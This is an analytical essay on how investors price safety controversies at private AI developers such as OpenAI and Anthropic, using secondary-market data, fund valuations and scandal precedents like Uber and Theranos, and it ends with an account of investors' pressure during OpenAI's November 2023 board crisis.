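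Brokers publish valuation estimates between these sales. In July the trading platform Caplight valued OpenAI at $933 billion, 20% more than three months earlier, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*. Such estimates draw on scattered bids and offers and a few completed trades. Zheng and Wilkins (2026), in *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch*, estimated that investors traded between $90.3 billion and $123.9 billion of American start-up shares directly in a year, but they could trace only $29.7 billion to tender offers and known trading firms and modelled the rest.

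Even when a trade is completed, its price may differ from the price of a share. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat transfers without their approval as void, so many buyers purchase an interest in a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold the shares. The price of that interest includes fees and the risk that the seller does not own what they are selling. In May 2026 Anthropic named eight firms that it had not authorised to trade its shares, and some holders briefly feared they had lost their investment. That fear could have lowered prices that week even if nobody thought less of Anthropic. Many buyers also have no right to information from the company, so they can't react to backsliding that has not become public.

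It is better to compare a broker's price with quotes from just before the controversy than with the last funding round alone, because a discount to that round may mean only that the round is old. Zheng and Wilkins reproduce figures from the trading platform Forge in which shares of companies that last raised money in 2021 sold at a median discount of 59% to that round's price. The median discount was 5% for companies that last raised money in 2025 and zero for those that did so in 2026.

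Demand can also collapse without showing up in prices, because a price is recorded only when shares sell. In April 2026 at least $600 million of OpenAI shares were on offer without buyers, while investors had $2 billion ready for Anthropic's, according to Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market*. Dave McClure, who buys such shares, told Business Insider that slower growth, executives' illness and departures, competition from Anthropic, and Elon Musk's lawsuit had reduced demand. The lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission, but buyers may have cared only about the possible damages.

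The smallest purchase that sellers will accept is another sign of demand. *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that, according to brokers in September, a buyer could get into OpenAI with only $500,000 to $1 million. Anthropic was then trading at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and one broker thought demand was three to five times supply. If so, there were enough buyers to replace many who withdrew over a controversy.

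### Mutual funds' published values

Fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price hold shares of private companies in mutual funds that customers can enter or leave on any trading day, so they must value those shares even when nobody is trading them. American funds generally publish the value of each holding once a quarter, about two months after the quarter ends. These valuations, called marks, can reflect bad news without a transaction. Fidelity, for example, wrote down its stake in the social network X by more than 70% in the two years after Musk bought the company.

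A mark is still an estimate by the fund's own staff, who start from the last funding round and often leave the value unchanged until the next. The Fundrise Innovation Fund, for example, kept reporting its 30 June 2026 figure of $21.70 in assets a share. Financial Samurai, a blog whose author owns shares in the fund, defended this on the grounds that Anthropic, OpenAI and the fund's other largest holding had not raised money at new valuations. Meanwhile, brokers' estimates of Anthropic's value rose by about a sixth between July and early September.

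Marks are most informative when several managers own the same class of share. If one manager cuts its valuation by 8% after a controversy and three others leave theirs unchanged, the disagreement suggests that the evidence for a loss is weak.

### Listed funds, tokens and derivatives

The Fundrise fund is a closed-end fund, meaning that it has a fixed number of shares, which trade on an exchange at whatever buyers will pay. The shares have a daily price, but it can differ greatly from the value of the fund's assets. Within days of its listing in March 2026, the fund reached $575 a share, more than 31 times its reported assets of $18.26 a share, and then fell 45% in a single session, as Ji reported in *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides*. The companies it owned had undergone no comparable change.

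On 19 November, shortly before Anthropic began trading, the Fundrise Innovation Fund was down 8.6% and a similar fund, Destiny Tech100, was down 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that Anthropic closed its first day 17% above its offer price. The funds probably fell because investors no longer needed to go through them to own Anthropic shares, but a researcher using the funds' prices to track Anthropic's reputation that morning would have recorded a loss.

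An investor claimed on X that Destiny Tech100 was trading 35% below the value of its assets, of which 40% was cash and 13% was OpenAI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026). If those figures are right, and the cash was worth its face value, buyers were paying 58% less than the reported value of the other assets. They may have distrusted the reported values or the fund's managers, and nobody can tell how much of the discount applied to the OpenAI stake.

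In September the investment firm ARK put a fund that holds OpenAI and Anthropic shares on the Ethereum blockchain, where people can trade digital claims called tokens. Lange (2026) warns in *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund* that holders may be unable to sell when they want to. If they cannot sell during a controversy, the price will not reflect their alarm.

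Perpetual futures come closest to a real share price. These are contracts with no expiry date whose holders gain or lose as a price moves, without owning the share. They trade around the clock, and Basar (2026), in *Pre-IPO Perpetuals Pass Anthropic Test*, judges them favourably after Anthropic's listing. But a contract that predicts an opening price well in the final days before a listing, when bankers have already published a price range, may be a poor guide a year earlier. The venues are also short-lived. Ventuals closed in June 2026 after $650 million of trading (BanklessTimes, *Ventuals Winds Down After $650M in Pre-IPO Perps Volume*, 2026), so its prices end a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

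### Listed backers and debt

A developer's listed investors have reliable daily share prices, so commentators watched Microsoft's when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But a loss at the developer may be small relative to the investor's total value, as it is with Alphabet and its AI lab. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% loss at OpenAI would be $62.5 billion. Microsoft's 23% stake would lose about $14 billion, or 0.5% of a company worth $3 trillion. Amazon owns about 5% of OpenAI and would lose about $3 billion, a little over 0.1% of a company worth $2.5 trillion. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, so it might recover some of that loss if customers switched there from OpenAI.

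SoftBank is a more sensitive indicator because OpenAI makes up far more of its value. A backer worth $150 billion with a 10% stake would lose about 4% of its value. But such a backer's shares also respond to its debts and to doubts about whether OpenAI can keep raising money. According to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026), the lower price OpenAI accepted in the autumn left one very large company facing a loss in its accounts and another more dependent on the flow of funding.

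Debt prices are a poor gauge of a modest loss of reputation. Lenders are owed the same interest and repayment however well the company does, so a controversy lowers the value of its debt only if default becomes likelier or lenders expect to recover less. If a controversy raised the yearly chance of default by 0.1 percentage points, and lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, they would want only about 0.06 percentage points more interest a year.

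Debt prices could help explain why investors reward a developer for dropping a safety commitment. If its shares rise while the price of its debt falls, investors probably expect both higher profits and a greater chance of ruin. If both rise, they may just expect the business to do better. The comparison is hard to make for OpenAI, which has raised money mainly by selling shares, and bank loans to private companies seldom have a public price. xAI is a possible test case, because it had raised $5 billion through bonds and loans shortly before Grok praised Hitler in July 2025. Traders have used the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with data centres, as a rough gauge of OpenAI's prospects, but that cost also reflects Oracle's own heavy borrowing.

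### Signs other than price

Negotiations provide evidence that a final valuation does not. Investors offered to buy into OpenAI at $1.2 trillion in September 2026, while the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. The company then pitched $1.4 trillion, but lowered this to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected. The result fell short of the company's hopes but was still 4% above the investors' first offer. A researcher who recorded only the cut would mistake a high initial asking price for a loss of reputation.

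The cut also had an obvious commercial explanation. Deutscher notes that AI shares fell in early October on a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was much lower than investors had believed. That news was closer in time to the cut than the Hugging Face break-in was.

A funding round that is smaller or slower than expected can also suggest weak demand. On 22 October OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion and wanted signatures by the end of the following week, Dina reported. By 6 November it had received $11 billion and was expected to raise up to $9 billion more. The shortfall is stronger evidence of weak demand than the timing, because investors normally send money some days after signing.

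Other signs are harder to observe. Investors who decline to take part rarely say why in public, and those who do may cite principle when their real concern was price. Extra protections in the share terms are better evidence if they first appear after a controversy. A developer may also have to pay more to keep staff who no longer trust it, which lowers profits even if no investor objects. But pay also rises for other reasons, such as competition for staff. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers packages reportedly worth $100 million or more, and rivals had to respond.

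Tender offers give a rough measure of staff confidence. In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold only about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion of shares the company had allowed them to sell, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Employees seem to have been optimistic about the share price, though they could also have been worried about safety.

### A penalty hidden inside OpenAI's growth

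OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March 2026, including the $122 billion that investors had just put in, to $1.25 trillion in the autumn, excluding new investment. Comparing these two figures shows what happened to the value of existing shares, because the autumn valuation also covers the March investors' money and shares. If OpenAI issued no other shares in between, the price per share rose by 47%. Starting from $730 billion, the March valuation without the new money, would give a rise of 71% but would count the March investors' own cash as growth.

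Suppose that a safety controversy during those months lowered the autumn price by either 10 basis points or 5%.

| | 10 basis points | 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn valuation without the penalty | $1,251 billion | $1,316 billion |
| Cost to shareholders | About $1.3 billion | About $66 billion |
| Rise since March without the penalty | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| Growth lost, at the average daily rate | Half a day | Four weeks |

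In the largest studies of listed companies, share prices fall by about ten basis points on average after bad news. A fall that small would be undetectable here, because negotiators were moving the price in steps of $50 billion or more. Even the 5% penalty is less than a quarter of the $300 billion gap between investors' first offer and what OpenAI thought it was worth. If that penalty had cut the gain in OpenAI's shares from 54% to 47%, no outsider could have known, and the same is true of Anthropic's rise that spring.

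The next table estimates how well each measure could detect a loss at OpenAI. The typical errors are rough assumptions about how much each measure might move for reasons unrelated to the controversy. The third column gives the smallest loss at OpenAI that would be statistically significant after one controversy. The last column gives the number of independent controversies a study would need for an even chance of detecting an average loss of 5%.

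| Measure | Typical error | Smallest loss visible after one controversy | Controversies needed to detect 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next funding round | 15% | 29% | 35 |
| Mutual fund marks | 10% | 20% | 16 |
| Broker quotes | 8% | 16% | 10 |
| Perpetual futures | 4% | 8% | 3 |
| Destiny Tech100, with 13% in OpenAI | 5% | 75% | About 230 |
| Microsoft, worth $3 trillion | 2% | 41% | 67 |
| Amazon, worth $2.5 trillion | 2% | More than OpenAI's entire value | About 980 |
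| Backer worth $150 billion with a 10% stake | 3.5% | 8% | 3 |

No measure would detect a 5% penalty from a single controversy. Several could if researchers averaged over enough controversies, although the two most sensitive measures have the shortest record and the exposure that is hardest to isolate. A penalty of 10 basis points is one-fiftieth as large, so detecting it would take 2,500 times as many controversies. That is more than 6,000 even with perpetual futures, so no study of private AI developers will ever detect a penalty that small.

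### The best feasible study

A useful study would fix its list of controversies before anyone looked at prices. Researchers would date each controversy from its first public report and separate accidents from revisions, missed deadlines, withdrawn resources and breaches. People who did not know how prices had moved would rate how serious each controversy was. Controversies that coincided with a major model release, revenue report or funding announcement would go into a separate group.

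The main data would be individual secondary trades and unfilled orders, which platforms such as Caplight, Hiive and Forge could supply in confidence. Each record would need the class of share, any fees, and the date buyer and seller agreed the price. The settlement date would be too late to use, because companies often have the right to buy the shares first, and Zheng and Wilkins note that this process can take 90 days or longer. Unfilled orders matter because a controversy might stop most trading without lowering the price of the few deals that go through.

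Researchers would then compare the developer with similar companies over the same weeks:

estimated loss = change in the comparison group's price − change in the developer's price

If OpenAI's shares fell by 3% in the month after a controversy while the comparison group rose by 2%, the estimated loss would be 5%. Rivals in the group could distort this estimate by gaining from the controversy or losing value along with OpenAI, as they can in an industry index of listed companies. A careful study would report one estimate using rival developers and another using large private technology companies that do not compete with them, such as Stripe and Databricks.

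Researchers could repeat the calculation on several hundred randomly chosen dates without a controversy to see how often gaps of that size arise by chance. This is safer than using the usual formulas, which assume frequent trading. They would also compare the company's charter before and after each funding round and use a model like Gornall and Strebulaev's to adjust for new investor protections. To isolate the reputational loss, they would subtract expected legal penalties, as researchers do for listed companies.

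Since Anthropic's listing, researchers can compare its last broker quotes, fund marks and futures prices with what the public paid for its shares, and so replace the assumed errors in the table with measured ones. The measured errors would be most reliable for the weeks just before the listing, when these substitutes for a share price were probably most accurate.

With 30 usable controversies and an error of 8% in each, such a study could detect an average loss, or an average reward, of about 3%. Controversies that overlap or affect several developers at once would make it less precise. Finding no effect would still rule out the sort of penalty that might change a developer's behaviour, at least for controversies like those in the sample.

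An experiment could supplement the trading data. Researchers would give professional investors two descriptions of a developer with the same revenue, growth and share terms, and ask what they would pay for shares under each. One description, chosen at random, would include a recently dropped commitment to outside testing. If the difference between an investor's two answers typically varied by 20 percentage points for unrelated reasons, a study of about 60 investors would have an even chance of detecting a 5% penalty. The answers would show how investors value a commitment when somebody points it out to them, which may never happen in a real funding round.

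## What scandals did to the value of other private technology companies

Scandals at four American start-ups in the 2010s are the closest precedents for a safety controversy at a private AI developer, because the start-ups' investors also had to judge the damage without a daily share price. Recorded losses in value ranged from zero for new Uber shares to 100% for Theranos.

| Company | What went wrong | Valuation before | Valuation after | Fall | Likely main cause |
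|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Harassment, evasion of regulators, alleged theft of trade secrets | $68 billion (2016) | $48 billion for existing shares, $68 billion for new ones (January 2018) | 29% or none | Conduct |
| Zenefits | Unlicensed insurance sales | $4.5 billion (May 2015) | $2 billion (June 2016) | 56% | Missed sales targets, then conduct |
| WeWork | Heavy losses and a founder's conflicts of interest | $47 billion (January 2019) | About $8 billion (October 2019) | 83% | Business prospects |
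| Theranos | The product did not work | $9 billion (2014) | Nothing (2018) | 100% | False claims about the product |

### Uber's two prices

In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer at the ride-hailing company Uber, wrote that its human resources department had dismissed her complaints of sexual harassment. Days later Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, sued Uber over allegedly stolen trade secrets. In March the *New York Times* reported that Uber had used software to hide its cars from officials enforcing local transport rules.

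In June five large investors demanded that Uber's co-founder, Travis Kalanick, resign as chief executive, and he did. One of them, the venture firm Benchmark, owned about 13% of the company, a stake worth almost $9 billion at Uber's last valuation. A 20% fall would have cost Benchmark about $1.8 billion. It could not have sold so many shares quickly without accepting a much lower price, so it had more to gain from replacing Kalanick than from selling.

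In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought roughly $8 billion of Uber shares from staff and earlier investors at a price that valued the company at $48 billion. The group also paid $1.25 billion for new shares at the old valuation of about $68 billion, so Uber avoided a down round. The average price across both purchases valued Uber at about $50 billion. The price of the new shares alone does not show any loss of value from the scandals.

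The lower price probably overstates the damage. Staff and early backers who had waited years for cash would have accepted some discount anyway, and new shares often carry better terms than the ones they held. If they would have sold at 10% below the last valuation in a normal year, the scandals lowered the price by about another 22%.

Mutual funds reacted later and less strongly. In early August 2017, Fortune (2017) reported that several funds had not changed their valuation of Uber in at least a year. *Unicorniphobia* (Platt, 2023) cites markdowns of up to 15% later that month, half a year after Fowler's post.

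Uber's conduct seems to explain most of the fall in its value, because the company was still growing fast, with the value of customers' bookings roughly doubling in the year to mid-2017. But some of the damage came through lost business. Card-spending data suggested that Uber's share of American ride-hailing sales fell from about 84% to 77% in the first five months of 2017, and in September London's transport authority refused to renew its licence.

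Lyft, Uber's main American rival, gained from the scandals. Its valuation rose by a third between April and October 2017, from $7.5 billion to $10 billion before new investment. Using Lyft as the comparison group would put Uber's estimated loss above 60%, which is clearly too high because some of Lyft's gain came from customers who had left Uber. Platt notes that the two companies had similar businesses and investors and followed the same securities rules, yet had very different reputations. He suggests that Lyft may have had milder leaders, smaller ambitions or just better publicity.

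Uber's value recovered quickly. Platt puts its lowest valuation at $54 billion, and by August 2018 it had reached $76 billion, above the previous peak. By then Uber had a new chief executive and had settled with Waymo. The recovery suggests that investors had mainly feared what Kalanick and the fight over control would do to the company, and had expected most customers to stay. Shares that funds had bought at $15.41 in 2014 were still worth about 2.7 times as much after Uber's disappointing first day on the stock exchange in 2019.

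### Zenefits and the investors who were made whole

Zenefits offered free software for managing staff and earned commissions on the health insurance customers bought through it. In May 2015 it raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion. That November *BuzzFeed News* reported that the company had let unlicensed staff sell insurance. It later emerged that Parker Conrad, the chief executive, had written a program that let trainee brokers spend less time on a training course than California required. Conrad resigned in February 2016.

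In June Zenefits cut the valuation of its last round to $2 billion. Investors in that round gave up their right to sue and received extra shares, which raised their stake from about 11% to 25%.

| | Before | After, without extra shares | After, with extra shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $4.5 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Investors in the last round | $500 million | $222 million | $500 million |
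| Everyone else | $4 billion | $1.78 billion | $1.5 billion |

The investors with the best claim to have been deceived lost nothing on paper, while everyone else's stakes lost 62.5% of their value. About $278 million of that loss went to compensating the deceived investors. Regulators' penalties were far smaller. California fined Zenefits $7 million, and the company and Conrad together paid the SEC almost $1 million to settle charges that they had misled investors.

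Most of the fall may have had little to do with the scandal. Fidelity had already cut its valuation of Zenefits shares by 48% in September 2015, when the company was missing its sales targets. Applied to the whole company, that markdown accounts for about $2.2 billion of the $2.5 billion fall, leaving about $300 million for everything that happened afterwards. The split is rough, because Fidelity may have already known about the licensing problems. The missed targets and the scandal are also connected, since unlicensed sales had helped Zenefits grow and obeying the law slowed it down.

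### WeWork and Theranos

WeWork took long leases on offices and rented them out for short periods. In August 2019 it published a prospectus for a planned stock-exchange listing. Investors learned that it had lost about $1.9 billion in 2018 on revenue of $1.8 billion. They also learned that Adam Neumann, its co-founder and chief executive, controlled the company through shares with 20 votes each and had leased it buildings he partly owned.

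*Private Company Lies* (Pollman, 2020) reports that Goldman Sachs had suggested WeWork might be worth $60 billion to $90 billion, but the company's existing valuation of $47 billion fell by 70% almost immediately. Adam Neumann, its chief executive, stepped down in September 2019, and SoftBank rescued the company in October at a valuation of about $8 billion. Neumann received an exit package worth up to $1.7 billion, while more than ten thousand employees were left with worthless share options.

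WeWork's prospectus revealed the losses and the conflicts of interest on the same day, so the timing of the fall in its valuation doesn't show how much each contributed. But WeWork's business prospects alone could explain the whole fall. IWG, a profitable listed competitor, was worth about 1.3 times its annual revenue. At that ratio WeWork, with annualised revenue of about $3.1 billion, would have been worth about $4 billion, half the valuation implied by SoftBank's rescue.

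Later events also suggest that governance was the smaller problem. In mid-September, Neumann offered to halve his votes per share, but too few investors came back to save the listing. His departure did not restore the valuation either. SoftBank valued WeWork at $2.9 billion in March 2020, although by then the pandemic was emptying offices. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Investors' estimates of WeWork's value had been unreliable. The Kenan Institute's *Taming Unicorns* reports that in one quarter, fund managers valued the same WeWork shares as if the company were worth $41 billion, $30 billion or $25 billion. Pollman reports that some investors said they had received no financial information before the prospectus. Without it, they could hardly have lowered their valuations because of the founder's conduct.

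Theranos, which claimed to run medical tests on a drop of blood, deceived people about its product. Starting in October 2015, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines and that its own devices were unreliable. The SEC later found that Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, and another executive had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014. The company's actual revenue that year was about $100,000.

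Nearly all of Theranos's lost value would count as the correction of an inflated price under the method that Karpoff and colleagues used for false accounts. Even at 100 times its revenue, an honest Theranos would have been worth $10 million, about 0.1% of its valuation, unless its patents added value. Some patients received wrong diagnoses or late treatment, but investors would have lost their money even if no patient had been harmed. By contrast, a dangerous AI model can still work well for paying customers.

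### Whether venture investors punish fraud

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers 614 cases of alleged fraud at American venture-backed companies founded since 2000. The allegations came from regulators, prosecutors, private lawsuits and news reports. Among companies that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had a detected case. To find out what predicts fraud, Dyck and colleagues followed almost 79,000 companies year by year and compared those that began a fraud with those that did not, allowing for industry, age, valuation and money raised.

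Companies whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to begin a fraud than other companies. One additional investor raised the risk by 8.4%, perhaps because each investor left the monitoring to the others. The risk also rose when the proportion of investors other than independent venture firms, such as mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign funds, increased by ten percentage points. Differences in ownership and control explained 5.6 times as much of the variation in fraud as the founders' age, sex, education and experience did.

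A company was also 27% more likely to commit fraud later if valuations in its industry were one standard deviation higher when it raised its first venture round. Investors competing to get into deals during a boom may check companies less carefully and accept weaker rights.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money during a boom from many investors, including sovereign funds and mutual fund managers. That is a reason to expect weak monitoring, but it is not evidence of fraud. Across the study's whole sample, a company had on average about a one in 1,500 chance of beginning a detected fraud in a given year. Large companies with many investors may also attract more scrutiny, and the study's adjustments might not fully remove that effect.

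Dyck and colleagues also checked whether accused founders were punished afterwards. They matched each one with a similar founder who had not been accused, then counted the new venture-backed companies that each started. Over the next six years, the accused founders started an average of 0.017 more companies, practically no difference. Conrad, for example, started another personnel software company, Rippling, which reached a valuation of $16.8 billion in 2025.

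The finding is weaker evidence about prices, because a founder who raises money at half the price he could otherwise have got counts the same as one whose price was unaffected. The sample also includes dismissed lawsuits and unproven allegations, which investors may have seen no reason to punish. It leaves out personal misconduct and breaches of labour law, so it would not cover the harassment at Uber.

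Investors who lose money to a fraud change their behaviour. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Lyu, 2022) studied 217 venture investors that had backed 81 fraudulent start-ups. It compared their investments in the two years before and after the authorities announced each case with those of other venture firms. The deceived investors made about 6% fewer deals afterwards, but their total spending did not fall significantly once Lyu allowed for differences such as age and size.

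The cut was clearer in the industry where the fraud had happened. Lyu's text reports a cut of 35% in the money invested and 8.4% in the number of deals, but the estimates in the paper's results table imply about 22% and 5%. A test using 165 pairs of similar venture firms gives about 23% and 7%, which supports the lower figures.

Investors who had put more money into the fraudulent company cut back more. Lyu attributes the cutbacks to learning and lost trust, though an investment firm that has lost money may also find it harder to raise its next fund. In some cases, the fraud may have revealed that a whole technology was less promising than investors had thought.

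Lyu's results are compatible with those of Dyck and colleagues, because a founder's next company can raise money from different investors. An AI developer that had deceived one backer could likewise seek funding from others.

### Why investors rarely sue

Investors in private companies seldom go to court. Winship (2024), in *Unicorn Shareholder Suits*, found shareholder lawsuits against only 6% of American unicorns between January 2015 and March 2020. By comparison, about 4% of listed companies faced a securities-fraud suit each year.

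Shareholders in a private company have more difficulty suing as a group, partly because their shares have no public price. When a listed company makes a false statement, its shareholders can sue together because courts presume that they all relied on a market price distorted by the statement. Shareholders in a private company usually have to show individually that they relied on the falsehood, and they have no sudden price fall to use as evidence. They also bought at different times under different contracts and receive less information.

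Venture firms in particular avoid suing to protect their reputation, because founders can choose whose money to take. Winship recalls that when Benchmark sued over control of Uber's board in August 2017, one headline read "What Was Benchmark Thinking?" Employees have less reason to protect a reputation among founders, so suits may become more common as more employees hold shares.

Lawsuits are also hard to win when the company made no clearly false statement. After Uber's valuation fell, a firefighters' pension fund sued the company, but the court dismissed the case because the fund had not identified a materially misleading statement. An investor who sued a developer for openly weakening a safety commitment would probably face the same difficulty. Zenefits' investors had a stronger claim, and they obtained their extra shares without going to court.

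Other people sue unicorns far more often. *Fraud in startups* (Gleason, Kannan and Rauch, 2022) reports that Imbierowicz and Rauch counted 1,723 lawsuits against 98 unicorns over an average of two and a half years, about seven per company per year. It says that the vast majority concerned fraudulent behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with the 614 cases in *Venture Fraud*, unless many suits concerned the same conduct or the definition of fraud was much looser.

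Gleason and colleagues argue that early investors often tolerate or encourage misconduct because they profit from fast growth and plan to sell before the problems emerge. Uber and Zenefits fit this pattern before their scandals. Both broke or evaded rules that would have slowed their growth, and investors paid higher prices in each round. Investors could benefit from that growth whether or not they wanted the rules broken.

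Lawsuits against the investors themselves could change that calculation. Epstein's *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* describes a study that found about a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era* (2026) gives the example of a former employee of Teespring, a struggling start-up, who won a judgment against the company but could not collect. He then sued one of its investors, alleging that a sale of the company's assets had benefited its backers and left it insolvent.

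### When a scandal becomes expensive

In these cases, companies lost a lot of value when investors learned that they had been deceived or that the company would grow more slowly than expected. Theranos and Zenefits misled investors directly. WeWork's investors stopped believing it would become hugely profitable after it published its prospectus. Uber's investors feared a longer fight over control, more lost customers and more bans, and its value recovered once those dangers eased.

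The e-cigarette maker Juul is another useful case because its victims were not its investors. In September 2018 the head of the US Food and Drug Administration called teenage vaping an epidemic. Three months later the tobacco company Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul, valuing it at $38 billion, more than twice its July valuation. Juul's value fell only when lawsuits and restrictions threatened its sales. By the end of 2019 Altria valued the same stake at about $4.2 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $12 billion.

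If AI investors behave in the same way, a developer's valuation should fall only a little if it openly drops a promise that protects the public, and more if it deceives investors about it. Research on listed companies also suggests this. The fall should also be larger if the news leads a government to block a release or large customers to leave. Researchers would have to decide which controversies threatened growth before looking at the valuations. Otherwise they could explain any large fall by assuming that investors feared slower growth.

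Five famous cases suggest this pattern but aren't enough to establish it, partly because scandals that do no financial damage attract little study. Platt complains that academic articles on the dangers of unicorns rely heavily on Uber and Theranos, and that one mentions Uber on almost three-quarters of its pages. His counterexample is the vaccine maker Moderna. As a private company, it had a toxic work culture, high turnover among senior scientists and a chief executive who often made extravagant claims, yet it reached a valuation of several billion dollars and went public in 2018.

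This kind of selection can greatly exaggerate the average penalty. Suppose 100 companies have scandals, and ten lose half their value while the other 90 lose nothing. The average loss is 5%. If researchers write about eight of the ten companies that lost value and only two of the 90 that didn't, the average loss in their sample is 40%.

Selection bias can also hide penalties. A small start-up that can't raise money after a scandal may close without anyone publishing a new valuation, so the data omit investors' refusal to fund it. This is less of a problem for the largest AI developers, because the press would report a failed funding round at OpenAI.

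## Investors and the reversal of OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. The company's investors helped to bring him back within five days, although they had no say over who ran it. By contrast, Benchmark, one of the investors that pushed out Uber's chief executive in 2017, had a board seat and a large stake in Uber.

### A board that investors could not remove

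OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation funded by donations. In 2019 it needed far more money for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary and sold investors a share of the profits, capped at up to 100 times their investment. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole group.

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors and can sue them for disloyalty, but a nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) criticize press coverage of Altman's dismissal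 for focusing on him instead of the nonprofit and its purposes.

Investors and staff nevertheless held nearly all of the financial interest. Tong, Hu and Godoy, in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, reported that Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, owned 49% of the operating company, other investors and employees owned 49%, and the nonprofit owned 2%. Most of the venture firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, at a valuation of $29 billion, which gave them about 1% of the company. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reported that this stake gave them a share of the profits but "limited leverage" and no control.

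Microsoft's one formal power came from the 2019 partnership agreement, which required investors to approve "Major Decisions", such as a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure, and weighted their votes by the money they had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, which gave it an effective veto, according to court filings described by the technology news site GeekWire. But only the board could dismiss the chief executive, and Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before he did.

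### From Friday to Tuesday

Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced the decision around noon California time on Friday, said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman and the head of research both resigned within hours.

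On Saturday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman to ask for a call and added, "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Thrive Capital, Tiger Global, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia also backed Altman over the weekend, according to GZERO Media's *Ask ChatGPT what will Sam Altman achieve for Microsoft*.

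On Sunday the directors refused Altman's demand for a new board and appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Some investors were consulting lawyers. Others were reportedly considering writing down their OpenAI shares to zero, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*.

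Altman spent part of Tuesday discussing possible directors with Microsoft's executives by text message. That night OpenAI announced that he would return as chief executive under a board made up of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The other three directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

### How investors put pressure on the board

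Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was probably its strongest means of pressure. The board had legal control of OpenAI, but much of the company's value lay in the skills of people who could leave. A mass resignation is usually hard to organise because each employee risks losing a salary and shares while colleagues stay behind. Microsoft removed most of that risk. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. This was more than $32 million for each of about 770 employees.

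The sum was almost twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, but Microsoft had a lot to protect. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, had sent its board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the investment, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's 2026 court testimony. Nadella said the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's staff to join Microsoft's competitors. The offer cost Microsoft very little, because the directors gave in before anybody had to move.

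OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power and cash. Microsoft had promised it $10 billion in January 2023, but *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that Microsoft had transferred only a fraction by November. The investment came in instalments, and a large part of it was cloud computing. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so it could keep running the existing models if the partnership collapsed. In a long dispute, OpenAI would have run short of money and servers, while Microsoft could still have offered its products.

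Microsoft does not seem to have openly threatened to withhold either. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership". But the directors could hardly have ignored the danger, because Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

The pending share sale gave employees a more immediate reason to want Altman back. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of up to $1 billion of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times the April valuation, and expected to complete it as soon as the following month, according to Clark, Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. Employees could see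 that buyers might withdraw, even without a threat from Thrive.

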